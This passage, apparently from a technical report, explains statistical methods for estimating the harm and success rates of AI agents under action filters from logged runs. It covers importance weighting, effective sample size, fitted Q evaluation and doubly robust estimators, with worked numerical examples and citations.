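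A fallback filter can make the variance grow much faster. In the earlier example where the agent chose the fallback once in 1,000 visits, it had a weight of 80.2. The second moment of the weight for a single step is 0.9 × 1² + 0.099 × 0.2² + 0.001 × 80.2², or about 7.3.

### Effective sample size

The second moment is easier to interpret as an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of live runs with the filter on that would give as precise an estimate as the weighted logs. For N logged runs with run weights W, it is approximately N/E[W²]. An operator can estimate it from the logs:

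effective sample size = (W₁ + … + W_N)² / (W₁² + … + W_N²)

The formula gives N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single run has all the weight. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces it to a 1992 technical report and shows that deriving it takes several approximations. One of these removes the outcome from the formula, which matters for rare harms.

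*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives both necessary and sufficient sample sizes in terms of the second moment of the importance weights. As the two distributions move apart, weighting succeeds if the sample size grows faster than the second moment and fails if it grows more slowly.

### From one step to fifty

Suppose 10% of the agent's proposals are risky in every state, and a soft filter accepts 20% of the risky ones and all of the others. The pass rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and E[f²] is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.904. The second moment of the weight f/0.92 is 0.904/0.8464 ≈ 1.068. One such step adds little variance, since 10,000 logged decisions still have an effective sample size of about 9,360.

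If the per-step second moment is the same in every state, the second moment for a whole run is the product of the per-step values. After 50 steps it is about 26.9, so 10,000 logged runs give an effective sample size of only about 370. The table compares this filter with a hard one that rejects every risky proposal.

| Filter | Second moment, 1 step | Second moment, 50 steps | Worth of 10,000 runs | Worth if only 5 of the 50 steps carry risk |
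|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft (accepts 20% of risky proposals) | 1.068 | 26.9 | about 370 | about 7,200 |
| Hard (accepts none) | 1.111 | 194 | about 52 | about 5,900 |

Under the hard filter, a logged run counts only if it contains no risky action in 50 steps. The probability of this is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so about 52 of the 10,000 runs count, each with a weight of 194.

Under the soft filter, every run has some weight, but the weights vary widely. A run with k risky actions has a weight of 0.2ᵏ/0.92⁵⁰. This is 64.7 for a run with no risky actions, 12.9 for a run with one, and 0.02 for a typical logged run, which has five. Runs with at most one risky action make up 3.4% of the log but would make up 70% of the filtered agent's runs.

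*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, as runs get longer, the weight of a typical run shrinks exponentially towards zero and the variance of the weighted estimate grows at least exponentially. The average weight stays at 1.

Multiplying the average second moment per step can give a badly wrong result when states differ. Suppose half of the tasks are like the one above and the filter never fires in the other half. The average second moment per step is 1.034. Multiplying it over 50 steps gives 5.3, which would make 10,000 runs worth about 1,900. The correct second moment is the average of 26.9 and 1, or about 13.9, so the runs are worth about 720. The operator can get a safe upper limit by using the second moment of the worst state at every step, as Liu and colleagues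 do in their variance bound.

### Why run length matters less than firing

The largest possible weight is a simpler guide to which filters an operator can evaluate. If a resampling filter rejects the agent's first proposal with probability q at each of T steps, no run can have a weight above 1/(1 − q)ᵀ, which is close to e^(qT) when q is small. The exponent qT is the average number of first proposals the filter rejects per run.

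A hard filter with a 0.1% chance of rejecting a first proposal at each of 1,000 steps has almost the same second moment as one with a 10% chance at each of 10 steps (2.72 and 2.87). With 10,000 logged runs, the effective sample size is about 3,700 in the first case and 3,500 in the second. The second moment depends much more on how many steps the filter acts at, and how strongly it acts there, than on the length of the run.

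Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive the corresponding result for off-policy evaluation in general. If no single-step weight exceeds C, their error bound for runs of H steps grows with the square root of Cᴴ/n, where n is the number of runs. The bound stops growing with H if C is at most 1 + k/H for a constant k. They regard this condition as a serious restriction because it only allows policies very close to the one that produced the logs, but an action filter that rarely fires meets it by design.

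Small errors in the estimated pass rate, Z, also multiply across steps. If an operator overestimates Z by 1% at each of 50 steps, every run weight comes out 39% too low.

Random errors in estimates of Z increase the variance even when they average out. If the operator estimates 1/Z by counting fresh proposals until one is accepted, this multiplies the second moment by 2 − Z at each step. In the 50-step example, the effective sample size of 10,000 runs falls from about 370 to about 8. Averaging ten such counts at each step raises it to about 250 but requires about 540 extra proposals per run.

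### Four ways to average the runs

*Whole-run weighting*, the method described earlier, averages the product of W and the run's score G. It is unbiased if the weights are correct. Its variance is (E[W²G²] − v²)/N, where v is the true average score under the filter.

*Per-decision weighting* relies on the fact that an action can't affect rewards the agent has already received. It multiplies the reward at step t only by the weights up to that step:

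estimate = (1/N) Σ over runs Σₜ (w₀ · w₁ · … · wₜ) rₜ

This estimate is also unbiased. For a harm rate, the reward is 1 at the step where harm first occurs and 0 at every other step, so a file deletion at step 5 is multiplied by five weights instead of 50. If harm is equally likely to occur first at any of the 50 steps, the average second moment of the weights falls from 26.9 to about 8.1. The log must record when harm first occurred. The method doesn't reduce variance for task success if the agent's work is judged only at the end.

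Per-decision weighting can have higher variance than whole-run weighting. Kallus and Uehara (2019) state in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that its error is always smaller, but Liu and colleagues found counterexamples. In one two-step problem, the variance was 0.12 for whole-run weighting and 0.245 for per-decision weighting. This can happen when rewards at different steps offset each other. If every run gains a point at its first step and loses one at its second, every run scores 0 and the whole-run estimate is exactly right, but the per-decision estimate fluctuates because it weights the two rewards differently. A first harm can occur at only one step of a run, so nothing can offset it. Liu and colleagues' analysis therefore implies that per-decision weighting never has higher variance when estimating first harms.

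*Self-normalised weighting* divides by the total weight instead of the number of runs:

estimate = Σ WᵢGᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of the scores, whereas a whole-run estimate of a harm rate can exceed 100%. It also cancels any error that affects all the weights equally, such as a pass rate that is 1% too high at every step of every run. The estimate's variance is approximately E[W²(G − v)²]/N.

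Normalising the weights introduces some bias, though Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, note that the estimate still converges on the right answer as the log grows. With only one logged run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's score, so on average it describes the unfiltered agent. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the average estimate moves from the logging policy's value towards the new policy's value as runs accumulate. With few runs, then, the estimate will tend to understate how much a filter reduces harm or task success.

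*Clipping* replaces every weight above some cap c with c, so W becomes min(W, c). This reduces the variance but leaves some of the filtered agent's behaviour out of the estimate, which biases it. If scores are never negative, the bias is always downwards.

The next table gives the average estimate and standard error for each of the four methods, calculated from the formulas above for 10,000 logged runs under the 50-step soft filter. To isolate the noise, we assume that success and harm are unrelated to the weights, and that first harms are spread evenly over the steps. The true success rate is 90% and the true harm rate is 1%.

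| Method | Success rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-run | 90% ± 4.8 points | 1% ± 0.52 points |
| Per-decision | 90% ± 4.8 points | 1% ± 0.29 points |
| Self-normalised | 90% ± 1.6 points | 1% ± 0.52 points |
| Clipped at 10 | 57% ± 1.8 points | 0.63% ± 0.20 points |
| 10,000 live runs, for comparison | 90% ± 0.3 points | 1% ± 0.10 points |

Self-normalisation greatly reduces the error in the success rate estimate but barely reduces it for the harm rate. When most runs score 1, much of the error comes from chance variation in the total weight, and dividing by that total removes it. A harm estimate depends mainly on which few harmful runs the log happens to contain. Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet (2017) similarly find in *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* that, for single decisions, ordinary weighting is close to optimal when outcomes are very noisy compared with their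 average, as rare harms are, but does poorly when outcomes are nearly certain.

Clipping gives the smallest standard error for the harm rate, so an operator could wrongly trust its estimate. It cuts the second moment from 26.9 to 3.9, but it also removes 37% of the filtered agent's behaviour, all of it from runs with at most one risky action. The estimated harm rate is therefore more than a third too low. Capping each step's weight separately would do nothing in this example, because no single-step weight exceeds 1/0.92, or 1.09, and the large weights come from multiplying these across steps.

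Clipping is common in training language models, where the goal is to find a useful direction for improvement. Even there, *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) points out that minimising variance is not enough once the weights are clipped, because the total error also includes the square of the bias. A downward bias in the harm rate is the worst kind for a safety estimate. An operator who clips should at least report how far the average weight has fallen below 1.

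### Dropping steps that barely matter

Some of the 50 steps may have no real effect on the outcome, but they still add noise to the weights. For example, a coding agent might often propose deleting temporary files, and a cautious filter would sometimes reject this, although the task would go the same way whether or not the files were deleted.

Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, remove them. Their method chooses a set of states where the agent's action hardly affects the return, and sets the weight to 1 at every visit to those states. If A is the product of the dropped weights and B is the product of the remaining ones, then

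true value = E[B·G] + Cov(A, B·G)

The estimator keeps the first term and ignores the second, so the size of its bias is the covariance between the dropped weights and the weighted score. But its variance grows exponentially only with the number of steps whose weights remain. If 45 of the 50 steps are harmless deletions, dropping their weights raises the effective sample size of 10,000 runs from about 370 to about 7,200.

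Bossens and Thomas tested the method in a simulated corridor where, in most positions, the agent's action doesn't affect how it moves. As they lengthened the corridor, the mean squared error of whole-run weighting rose from 0.0067 to 0.3026, while that of the state-based version rose only from 0.0019 to 0.0031. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the gains were small and inconsistent. When they dropped states, the error of self-normalised weighting fell from 8,234 to 7,949 at an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, but rose from 441 to 473 at 250 steps.

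The bias arises because setting a weight to 1 treats the agent as unfiltered in that state. The estimate therefore correctly describes a filter that is switched off in all the dropped states. Suppose the agent takes a risky action 10% of the time at a dropped step, and the filter would cut this to 2.2%. If 5% of runs end in harm after the risky action and 1% do otherwise, the true harm rate under the filter is 1.09%, but the estimate is 1.4%. The operator could remove the bias by switching the filter off in the dropped states, if the extra harm is acceptable.

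Choosing which states to drop is hard. Bossens and Thomas offer two methods, one that estimates the covariance from the logs and one that fits a model of the environment and drops states where every action has nearly the same predicted return. They acknowledge that either estimate may be highly inaccurate. The problem is worse when harms are rare, because a state can look unimportant if the log contains no case where a bad choice there caused damage. Dropping steps by age instead of by state can also discard steps that matter. In the longest corridor, the first move determined the final reward, so a method that keeps only the most recent weights had an error of 23.7.

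A related approach, used in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), replaces the product of weights with a single ratio for each state and action, which is how often the new policy would reach that pair divided by how often the logging policy did. Jiang and Xie use an example with one state and two equally likely actions to show why this can help. Suppose the new policy always picks the first action over 20 steps. Weighting whole runs requires a logged run that picked the first action every time, and only about one run in a million will. The ratio can use every logged example of that action in that state, and 10,000 runs contain about 100,000 of them.

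*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies visit ratios to agent auditing and warns that the estimates are imprecise where the logs rarely contain what the audited policy often does. Language-model agents pose a more basic problem because, as *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, each generated token extends the state, so the possible states form a branching tree. If the state includes the whole conversation, only one sequence of actions and responses leads to it. The visit ratio then equals the product of all the weights up to that point, and the method reduces to per-decision weighting. Visit ratios can help only if the operator finds a shorter description of the state that still captures everything relevant to what happens next.

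### Why rare harms need their own check

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it can't be used to check whether the log contains enough harmful runs. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the logged and target distributions are identical, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is N, the full number of samples. The error in an event's estimated probability, relative to its true probability, still grows without limit as the event becomes rarer.

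Suppose the soft filter acts at only 5 of the 50 steps, so that 10,000 logged runs have an effective sample size of 7,200. Ten of the runs ended in harm. Eight of those contain one risky action at a filtered step, which gives each a weight of 0.303. The other two contain none and have a weight of 1.517 each. The weighted total is 5.46, so the estimated harm rate under the filter is 0.055%, down from 0.1% without it. The two higher-weight runs supply 56% of that estimate. One fewer such run in the log would lower the estimate to 0.039%, and one more would raise it to 0.070%.

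Elvira and colleagues propose a version of the effective sample size that includes the outcome by multiplying each weight by the size of the run's score. For a harm rate, this means applying the usual formula to the harmful runs alone. In the example, the result is about 5.6, which is a much better guide to the harm estimate than 7,200. The largest share held by any one run is also useful. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) records it in a study of financial losses to detect estimates dominated by a few extreme samples. Among the harmful runs here, it is 28%. An operator should report both figures alongside the raw number of harmful runs, and read each of those runs, since one mislabelled run could change the result by about a quarter.

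Even these checks only cover what is in the log. In the example with the rarely used fallback, the second moment of 7.3 gives 1,000 visits an effective sample size of about 136. But if the log happens to contain no use of the fallback, the effective sample size calculated from it is about 937, so the estimate looks most reliable when the log lacks the most important action. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves a similar general result about the common practice of estimating the variance from the same weighted sample. For any chosen tolerance, the estimated variance is very likely to fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. Operators therefore need to calculate the second moment from the filter's rules and the agent's action probabilities wherever they can, instead of relying on the weights in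 the log.

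## Adding a model of what happens next

Importance weights correct for how often the filtered agent would take each action, but they don't use the logs' information about how the environment responds. If thousands of logged runs show that overwriting a file without a backup often destroys data, an operator can fit a model to that pattern and apply it to any filter that changes how often the agent overwrites files. Such a model can make estimates much less noisy, but its errors can also bias them.

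### Fitted Q evaluation

Let Q(s,a) be the average score the agent would collect from state s onwards if it took action a now and acted through the filter at every later step. The value of the state, V(s), is the average of Q over the actions the filtered agent would take there. For a filter that rejects and resamples,

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) f(s,a) Q(s,a) / Z(s)

and for a filter with a single fallback action b,

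V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [f(s,a) Q(s,a) + (1 − f(s,a)) Q(s,b)]

Fitted Q evaluation estimates these quantities by working backwards through the logs. At the last step, the operator fits a regression that predicts the reward from the state and the action, then uses the formula for V to turn those predictions into a value for each state. One step earlier, the operator sets the target for each logged action to its reward plus V of the next state, and fits a new regression to those targets. The operator repeats this back to the first step and averages V over the starting states.

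Suppose a coding agent first decides whether to back up a file, then whether to overwrite it or make a small edit. Without a filter, it picks the risky options, skipping the backup and overwriting, half the time at each step. The filter accepts risky options with probability 0.25 and resamples after a rejection, so the filtered agent picks them 0.125/0.625 = 20% of the time. In the logs, overwriting ends in harm 5% of the time with a backup and 30% without one, while a small edit ends in harm 1% of the time in either case.

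| State at the second step | Harm after overwriting | Harm after editing | V with the filter | V without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 5% | 1% | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| No backup | 30% | 1% | 6.8% | 15.5% |

The first-step targets are therefore 1.8% for backing up and 6.8% for skipping. The estimated harm rate under the filter is 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 6.8% = 2.8%, compared with 9.25% without it.

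To evaluate a different filter, the operator changes the averaging formula and works backwards from the last step again. If this filter replaced rejected options with the safe ones instead of resampling, the estimate would be 1.9%. The last-step regression stays the same, but the operator must refit the earlier ones because their targets include the filter's later effects. Like importance weighting, the method can't evaluate a filter that sends messages to the agent.

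### Errors at actions the agent rarely took

A regression gives a prediction for every action, including those it has hardly any data on. In the earlier example with the rare fallback, the agent chose the fallback on 0.1% of visits and the filter raised this to 8.02%. Suppose the fallback causes harm 5% of the time but the model predicts 1%. The estimated harm rate per visit is then 0.32 percentage points too low. If the operator checks the model's average prediction against held-out logs, the same mistake lowers that average by 0.004 points. The ratio between the two errors is the fallback's importance weight, 80.2.

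*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) shows formally that a good approximation on logged actions does not limit the error on actions outside the logs. Resampling filters are safer in this respect because they make no action more than 1/Z times as common in any given state. But errors also matter more in states that the filtered agent visits more often than the unfiltered one did.

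Fitted Q evaluation has a second problem in long runs, where operators often use one regression for all steps and refit it many times. Errors from one round feed into the next round's targets, and they can persist even if the chosen family of functions contains the exact answer. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, attribute this to each regression minimising its average error over the logged states and actions, which the filtered agent would visit in different proportions. A more flexible family can make the problem worse, because it also has to fit the targets that its additional functions generate.

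Their remedy is to weight each logged transition by the visit ratio for its state and action, as described earlier. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, each round of the default version of their method multiplies the distance to its final answer by at most √γ. However, the weighting requires the overlap condition again.

### Correcting the model with weighted residuals

The logs themselves can correct the model. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from an estimator for single decisions:

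estimate = V̂(s) + w(s,a) · [r − Q̂(s,a)]

The hats mark the model's predictions. The first term is the model's estimate. The bracket is the residual, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted for that action, and w is the usual importance weight.

Suppose the model predicts that overwriting causes harm 10% of the time in the state with no backup, when the true rate is 30%. Its estimate is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, below the true 6.8%. A log of 1,000 visits contains 500 overwrites on average, of which 150 are harmful and the model predicts 50, so the residuals add up to 100. Each overwrite has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which makes the correction 40 per 1,000 visits, or 4 percentage points. The residuals for edits cancel out, so the corrected estimate is 2.8% + 4% = 6.8%.

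If the weights are correct, the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. If the model is correct instead, the residuals average zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate, provided that V̂ uses the filter's true action probabilities. The estimator is called *doubly robust* because only one of the two, the weights or the model, has to be correct.

The gain in precision depends on the outcome. For 1,000 visits to this state, even a perfect model reduces the standard error of the harm estimate only from 0.57 to 0.54 points. Knowing that an overwrite is harmful 30% of the time leaves most of the uncertainty about whether a particular overwrite will be harmful. If the task succeeds after 90% of overwrites and 95% of edits, a perfect model reduces the standard error of the success rate from 2.0 to 0.82 points, but self-normalised weighting achieves 0.83 without a model.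 A model helps more when its predictions differ greatly between states or actions.

For runs of several steps, Jiang and Li apply the correction recursively from the last step:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

where D is zero after the final step. If the model predicts zero everywhere, this reduces to per-decision weighting. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator must fit Q̂ on different runs from those used for the correction. Splitting the log into parts, and correcting each part with a model fitted to the others, lets every run contribute.

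Jiang and Li show that the variance at each step comes from the environment's response, the agent's choice of action and randomness in the reward. A better model reduces only the part due to the agent's choice. The other two remain, multiplied by the squared weights from earlier steps, so the variance can still be enormous over a long run.

Their experiments used target policies of the form

(1 − α) · trained policy + α · logging policy

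with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This mixture is identical to a soft fallback filter that accepts every proposal with probability α and otherwise substitutes the trained policy's action. One test used Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The logs held 5,000 runs of up to 100 steps, with actions chosen at random from three options. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller error than ordinary and self-normalised weighting at all four values of α, even when those methods used all the data. A version with a constant guess in place of a fitted model also beat them most of the time.

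The advantage was less consistent in a sailing simulation, where self-normalised weighting did equally well for two of the four mixtures. In a third test, on simulated emails to charity donors, a variant of the estimator did best at every α. It beat self-normalised weighting when the target policy was far from the logging policy, and beat regression alone when the two were close. However, this variant assumes that the fitted model of the environment's transitions is correct, and Jiang and Li had fitted that model in the same way as the simulator that supplied the true answers.

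These policies differ from the logged one much more than a typical filtered policy would. Even at α = 0.75, the second moment of the weight for one Mountain Car step is 1.125 if the trained policy always picks a single action. Over 100 steps, this grows to about 130,000, compared with 26.9 for the earlier 50-step soft filter.

### Weighting states instead of histories

Two runs that reach the same state by different routes can get different whole-run weights. If the state contains everything that affects what happens next, the route no longer matters. The operator can then replace each run's accumulated weight with the average weight of all runs that reached the same state at the same step. This average is the state ratio, ρ(s), which is how often the filtered agent would be in that state at that step divided by how often the logged agent was.

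Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate the ratio by working forwards from the logged share of runs in each initial state. For each state, they apply one-step weights to the logged actions to estimate where the new policy would go next. Chaining these estimates gives the new policy's distribution over states at every step. They then multiply each state's share by its average reward, which they also estimate using only one-step weights.

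In the 50-step example, suppose each action might cause immediate harm but always leaves the agent in the same state. The state ratio is then 1 at every step, so for a reward at step 50, 10,000 logged runs are worth about 9,360 live runs instead of 370.

The gain disappears if the state records too much about the route. If the agent behaves differently after its first risky action, for example, the state must record whether it has taken one. The state ratio for runs with no risky action in the first 50 steps is then 64.7, the same as their whole-run weight.

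Xie and colleagues prove that, for n runs of H steps, the mean squared error of their method is at most proportional to H³/n times the largest one-step weight times the largest state ratio. This bound therefore grows polynomially with run length only if the state ratios stay bounded. If both maxima are within about 1/H of 1, the bound improves to H²/n. A resampling filter that rarely fires can meet this condition.

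They also tested a case where the agent could recognise only one state, which it visited every other step. They used the state ratio at each visit and multiplied action weights only between visits. This beat both ordinary and self-normalised weighting of histories. A coding agent could have similar checkpoints if it regularly started a fresh session, carrying over only the repository. The weights could then restart at each checkpoint, using the ratio for the repository's condition.

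An estimator can also combine state ratios with a value model. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bias of this estimator is the average product of two errors, one in the state ratio and one in the value model. The bias is therefore zero if either is exact, and small if both are nearly right. The combined estimator is not guaranteed to have lower variance than either method alone.

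### Policies defined by how they differ from the logged one

Most research on off-policy evaluation assumes that the analyst can write down the new policy in advance, but a filter only specifies how to change what the agent would have done. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) studies policies of this kind, with examples from health rather than AI agents. One example is a programme that adds some minutes of weekly exercise to what each elderly person already does. Kallus and Uehara argue that people are more likely to follow small changes, and that small changes make good overlap easier to ensure.

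Their *tilting policies* match resampling filters. The analyst chooses a function u and reweights the logged policy:

π⁺(a|s) = u(a) π(a|s) / Σ u(a′) π(a′|s)

With u = f, this is πf/Z. Multiplying u by a constant changes nothing, so any positive u that has a maximum corresponds to some acceptance rule. No weight can exceed the largest value of u divided by the smallest, so if a filter accepts every action with probability at least 0.2, no weight exceeds 5. Kallus and Uehara let u depend on the action and the step but not on the state. Their derivation also seems to work for a known f(s,a), because it handles the action probabilities in each state separately.

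Their *modified treatment policies* match filters that alter the proposed action. A function τ takes the state and the natural action, meaning the one the agent would have taken anyway, and returns the action that goes ahead. A filter that reduces every steering angle by 10% fits this definition well. A filter that moves all angles above 22 degrees to exactly 22 also has a valid τ, but the weights still fail for the reason given earlier. In addition, τ can't involve chance. A soft filter that alters only some of the proposals of a given action is therefore outside their theorems, although its value is easy to write down:

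V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [f(s,a) Q(s,a) + (1 − f(s,a)) Q(s,τ(s,a))]

### The cost of not knowing π

Kallus and Uehara assume that the analyst doesn't know π and must estimate it from the logs. A filter's behaviour depends on π, so the policy being evaluated is also unknown. They measure the resulting loss of precision with an efficiency bound, which is the smallest variance, multiplied by the number of runs, that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with a large log.

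Let m = ρ(s) · w(s,a), the state ratio multiplied by the one-step weight, and let s′ be the next state. If π is known, the bound is

Σₜ E[m² Var(r + V(s′) | s,a)]

Not knowing π adds a further term. For tilting policies, it is

Σₜ E[m² (Q(s,a) − V(s))²]

and for modified treatment policies, with a′ as the agent's next proposal, it is

Σₜ E[m² Var(Q(s′,τ(s′,a′)) | s′)]

The last sum also includes the first proposal of the run, with m = 1.

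Under tilting, the extra variance in the harm estimate depends on how much the actions in a state differ in value. In the no-backup state, the variance rises by 29%, so the operator needs 29% more logs for the same precision. For modified treatment policies, the extra variance depends on how much the altered actions differ in value. If the filter sent every proposal in a state to the same action, there would be no extra variance, because π would no longer matter.

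Kallus and Uehara do not subtract V in the extra term for tilting. This looks like a mistake, because their version would add variance even if every action always earned the same reward, when there would be nothing to estimate. The term above follows from the variance of their estimator.

All three bounds are at most C · C′ · R² · H², where C is the largest one-step weight, C′ the largest state ratio and R the largest reward per step. Not knowing π therefore makes estimates noisier but doesn't by itself bring back exponential growth.

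### Why resampling needs a good estimate of π

Even with a perfect value model, evaluating a resampling filter requires accurate estimates of how often the agent proposes each action. Suppose the operator knows the exact harm rates in the no-backup state but estimates that the agent proposes overwriting 40% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The operator would then predict that the filtered agent overwrites 14.3% of the time, when the true rate is 20%, and would put the harm rate at 5.1% instead of 6.8%.

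Jiang and Li's correction can't fix this. The model predicts the outcome of each action correctly, so the residuals average zero and the estimate stays at 5.1%. Kallus and Uehara use a different residual, which for a single step gives

estimate = V̂(s) + ŵ(s,a) · [r − V̂(s)]

This compares the outcome with the average for the state instead of the prediction for the action, so it also picks up errors in the mix of actions. In the example, it gives 6.6%, removing about nine tenths of the error. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the error in π, so halving the error in π would cut the remaining error to about a quarter.

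The final estimate therefore converges to the right answer only if the estimate of π does, along with either the value model or the state ratios. Kallus and Uehara call this partial double robustness. The individual estimates can converge slowly because only the products of their errors affect the final estimate. If two of them are each off by around 0.1, they add an error of about 0.01, which is similar to the ordinary sampling error with 10,000 runs. V̂ must be computed by averaging Q̂ over the estimated filtered policy, because fitting it separately can break this property.

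Filters that alter actions don't have this problem. The operator can apply τ to every logged proposal, look up the value of each altered action and take the average. This step doesn't need π because the logged proposals already occur in the right proportions. The full estimator converges if either the value model is right or both π and the state ratios are. Fallback filters have a similar advantage because their formula for V is a plain average over proposals, whereas the formula for resampling also divides by Z.

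Operators of language-model agents can often avoid the problem, because if they still have the model and its settings, they can compute the probability of any logged output, and π is known. They can't do this if the provider has withdrawn the model or doesn't reveal probabilities. The second-best option is to estimate π. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes classifiers trained to estimate how a coaching system had chosen its tools and its style of reply. Over 23 sessions, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools, the latter larger than the 0.1 error in the example above.

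Kallus and Uehara tested their estimators in a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states and six actions. The logging policy was close to optimal. Each test used a single run of 10,000 to 100,000 steps and was repeated 60 times. Their tilting policy gave the six actions weights of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which corresponds to a resampling filter with acceptance probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their modified treatment policy shifted each action to another according to the state.

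The researchers compared their estimators, which combine a value model with state ratios, with methods that use only one of the two. All of them did well when both components were accurate. When the researchers added large random errors to one component at a time, the method that relied on that component alone failed, while the combined estimators still did well. This supports the theory, but the researchers never corrupted the estimate of π, the one estimate that tilting always requires. They estimated π by counting actions in each of the 2,000 states, which is impossible for an agent that almost never sees the same state twice.

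### Agents that condition on a whole transcript

The polynomial bounds require a Markov state, one that contains everything relevant to what happens next. Kallus and Uehara also analyse processes where the whole history matters. In these processes, the state ratio becomes the product of all earlier weights, as visit ratios do. They prove that the efficiency bound then grows at least exponentially with run length if some noise remains at each step.

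The growth rate depends on the average logarithm of the weight over the filtered agent's own actions. For the soft filter in the 50-step example, that average is 0.048 per step. The lower bound on the variance therefore grows by a factor of at least 11 over 50 steps and about 15,000 over 200. Language-model agents that read their whole transcript before each action fall in this category unless the operator can find a shorter state.

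Even a perfect value model can leave high variance. Jiang and Li prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the state is the full history, and the doubly robust estimator with a perfect value model exactly reaches it. The remaining variance comes from the environment's own randomness, multiplied by the squared weights of whole histories. It can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but history-based weights can still work over 1,000 steps if the filter rarely fires, as the earlier comparison of short and long runs showed.

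Using a summary as the state makes the weights less noisy, but it can introduce bias. Suppose an agent opens an untrusted web page in half of its runs, and a filter reduces this to 20%. The page contains planted instructions that lead to harm 10% of the time, and runs that don't open it are never harmful, so the true harm rate under the filter is 2%. If the operator's summary lists only the files on disk, runs with and without the page look identical at the next step. Both fitted Q evaluation and state weighting then predict the unfiltered harm rate of 5% instead of 2%.

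The doubly robust estimator can use the same poor summary without becoming biased. If the value model uses only the files but the weights come from the full transcript, the weighted residuals bring the estimate back to 2%, though the poor model makes it noisier. Avoiding bias is a good reason to combine an approximate model with exact weights when the operator knows π and the filter rarely fires.

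Researchers have also used short windows of past and future observations. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2022) shows that this can avoid exponential growth with run length for policies with short memories, though growth may still be exponential in the length of the window. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (2024) extends the approach to policies with longer memories, but finds that coverage quickly worsens when the memory holds rich information, as a language model's transcript does.

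*Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) shows how hard the problem can be even if the analyst knows exactly how the environment works. In its example, the logged agent turns left or right at random. Two new policies turn left every time until the last decision, when one goes left and succeeds while the other goes right and fails. After any history that includes a right turn, the two policies act identically. A method that consults the policies only on logged histories can't tell them apart unless the log contains the all-left history. With 20 decisions, about one run in a million produces that history.

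Running each policy in the known environment would reveal the difference. Zhang and Jiang therefore recommend fitting a model of the environment and running the new policy in it to see what the policy does after histories missing from the logs. They prove that this avoids exponential growth under conditions that include good coverage in the logs and a set of candidate models that contains the true one. If the logged agent itself used its history, as language-model agents do, their proof also requires each single observation to be informative about the environment's hidden state. They leave open the case where only a longer series of observations is informative, and suspect that it is intractable.

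With an action filter, this approach runs the real agent and the real filter in a simulated environment learned from the logs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea without a filter, on agents that answered questions, shopped online and did simulated household and science tasks. Over six comparisons, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.82 for the learned simulator, 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator. Each comparison ranked only five or ten policies, and most of the policies were versions of a few agents with different amounts of random behaviour added.

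Those policies also differed greatly from the logged ones, with importance weights that spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. A filter that rarely fires changes the agent far less, so the doubly robust estimator should do better for such a filter than it did in this test. A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the simulator can predict a harm rate. To do that, it would have to reproduce how the environment responds to rare harmful actions, which have the fewest logged examples.

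## Comparing candidate filters and bounding their harm rates

An operator with several candidate filters wants to know which one is best and whether its harm rate is below an acceptable ceiling. The operator can often rank two similar filters with far less logged data than it takes to estimate either one's harm rate precisely.

### Shared logs and paired estimates

Suppose 10% of an agent's proposed actions are risky. Risky actions cause harm 30% of the time and all other actions 1% of the time. Two filters resample after a rejection and accept every action that isn't risky. Filter A accepts risky actions with probability 0.2 and filter B with probability 0.3, so their pass rates are 0.92 and 0.93. The true harm rates are 1.63% under A and 1.94% under B.

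| Action | Weight under A | Weight under B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.217 | 0.323 | +0.105 |
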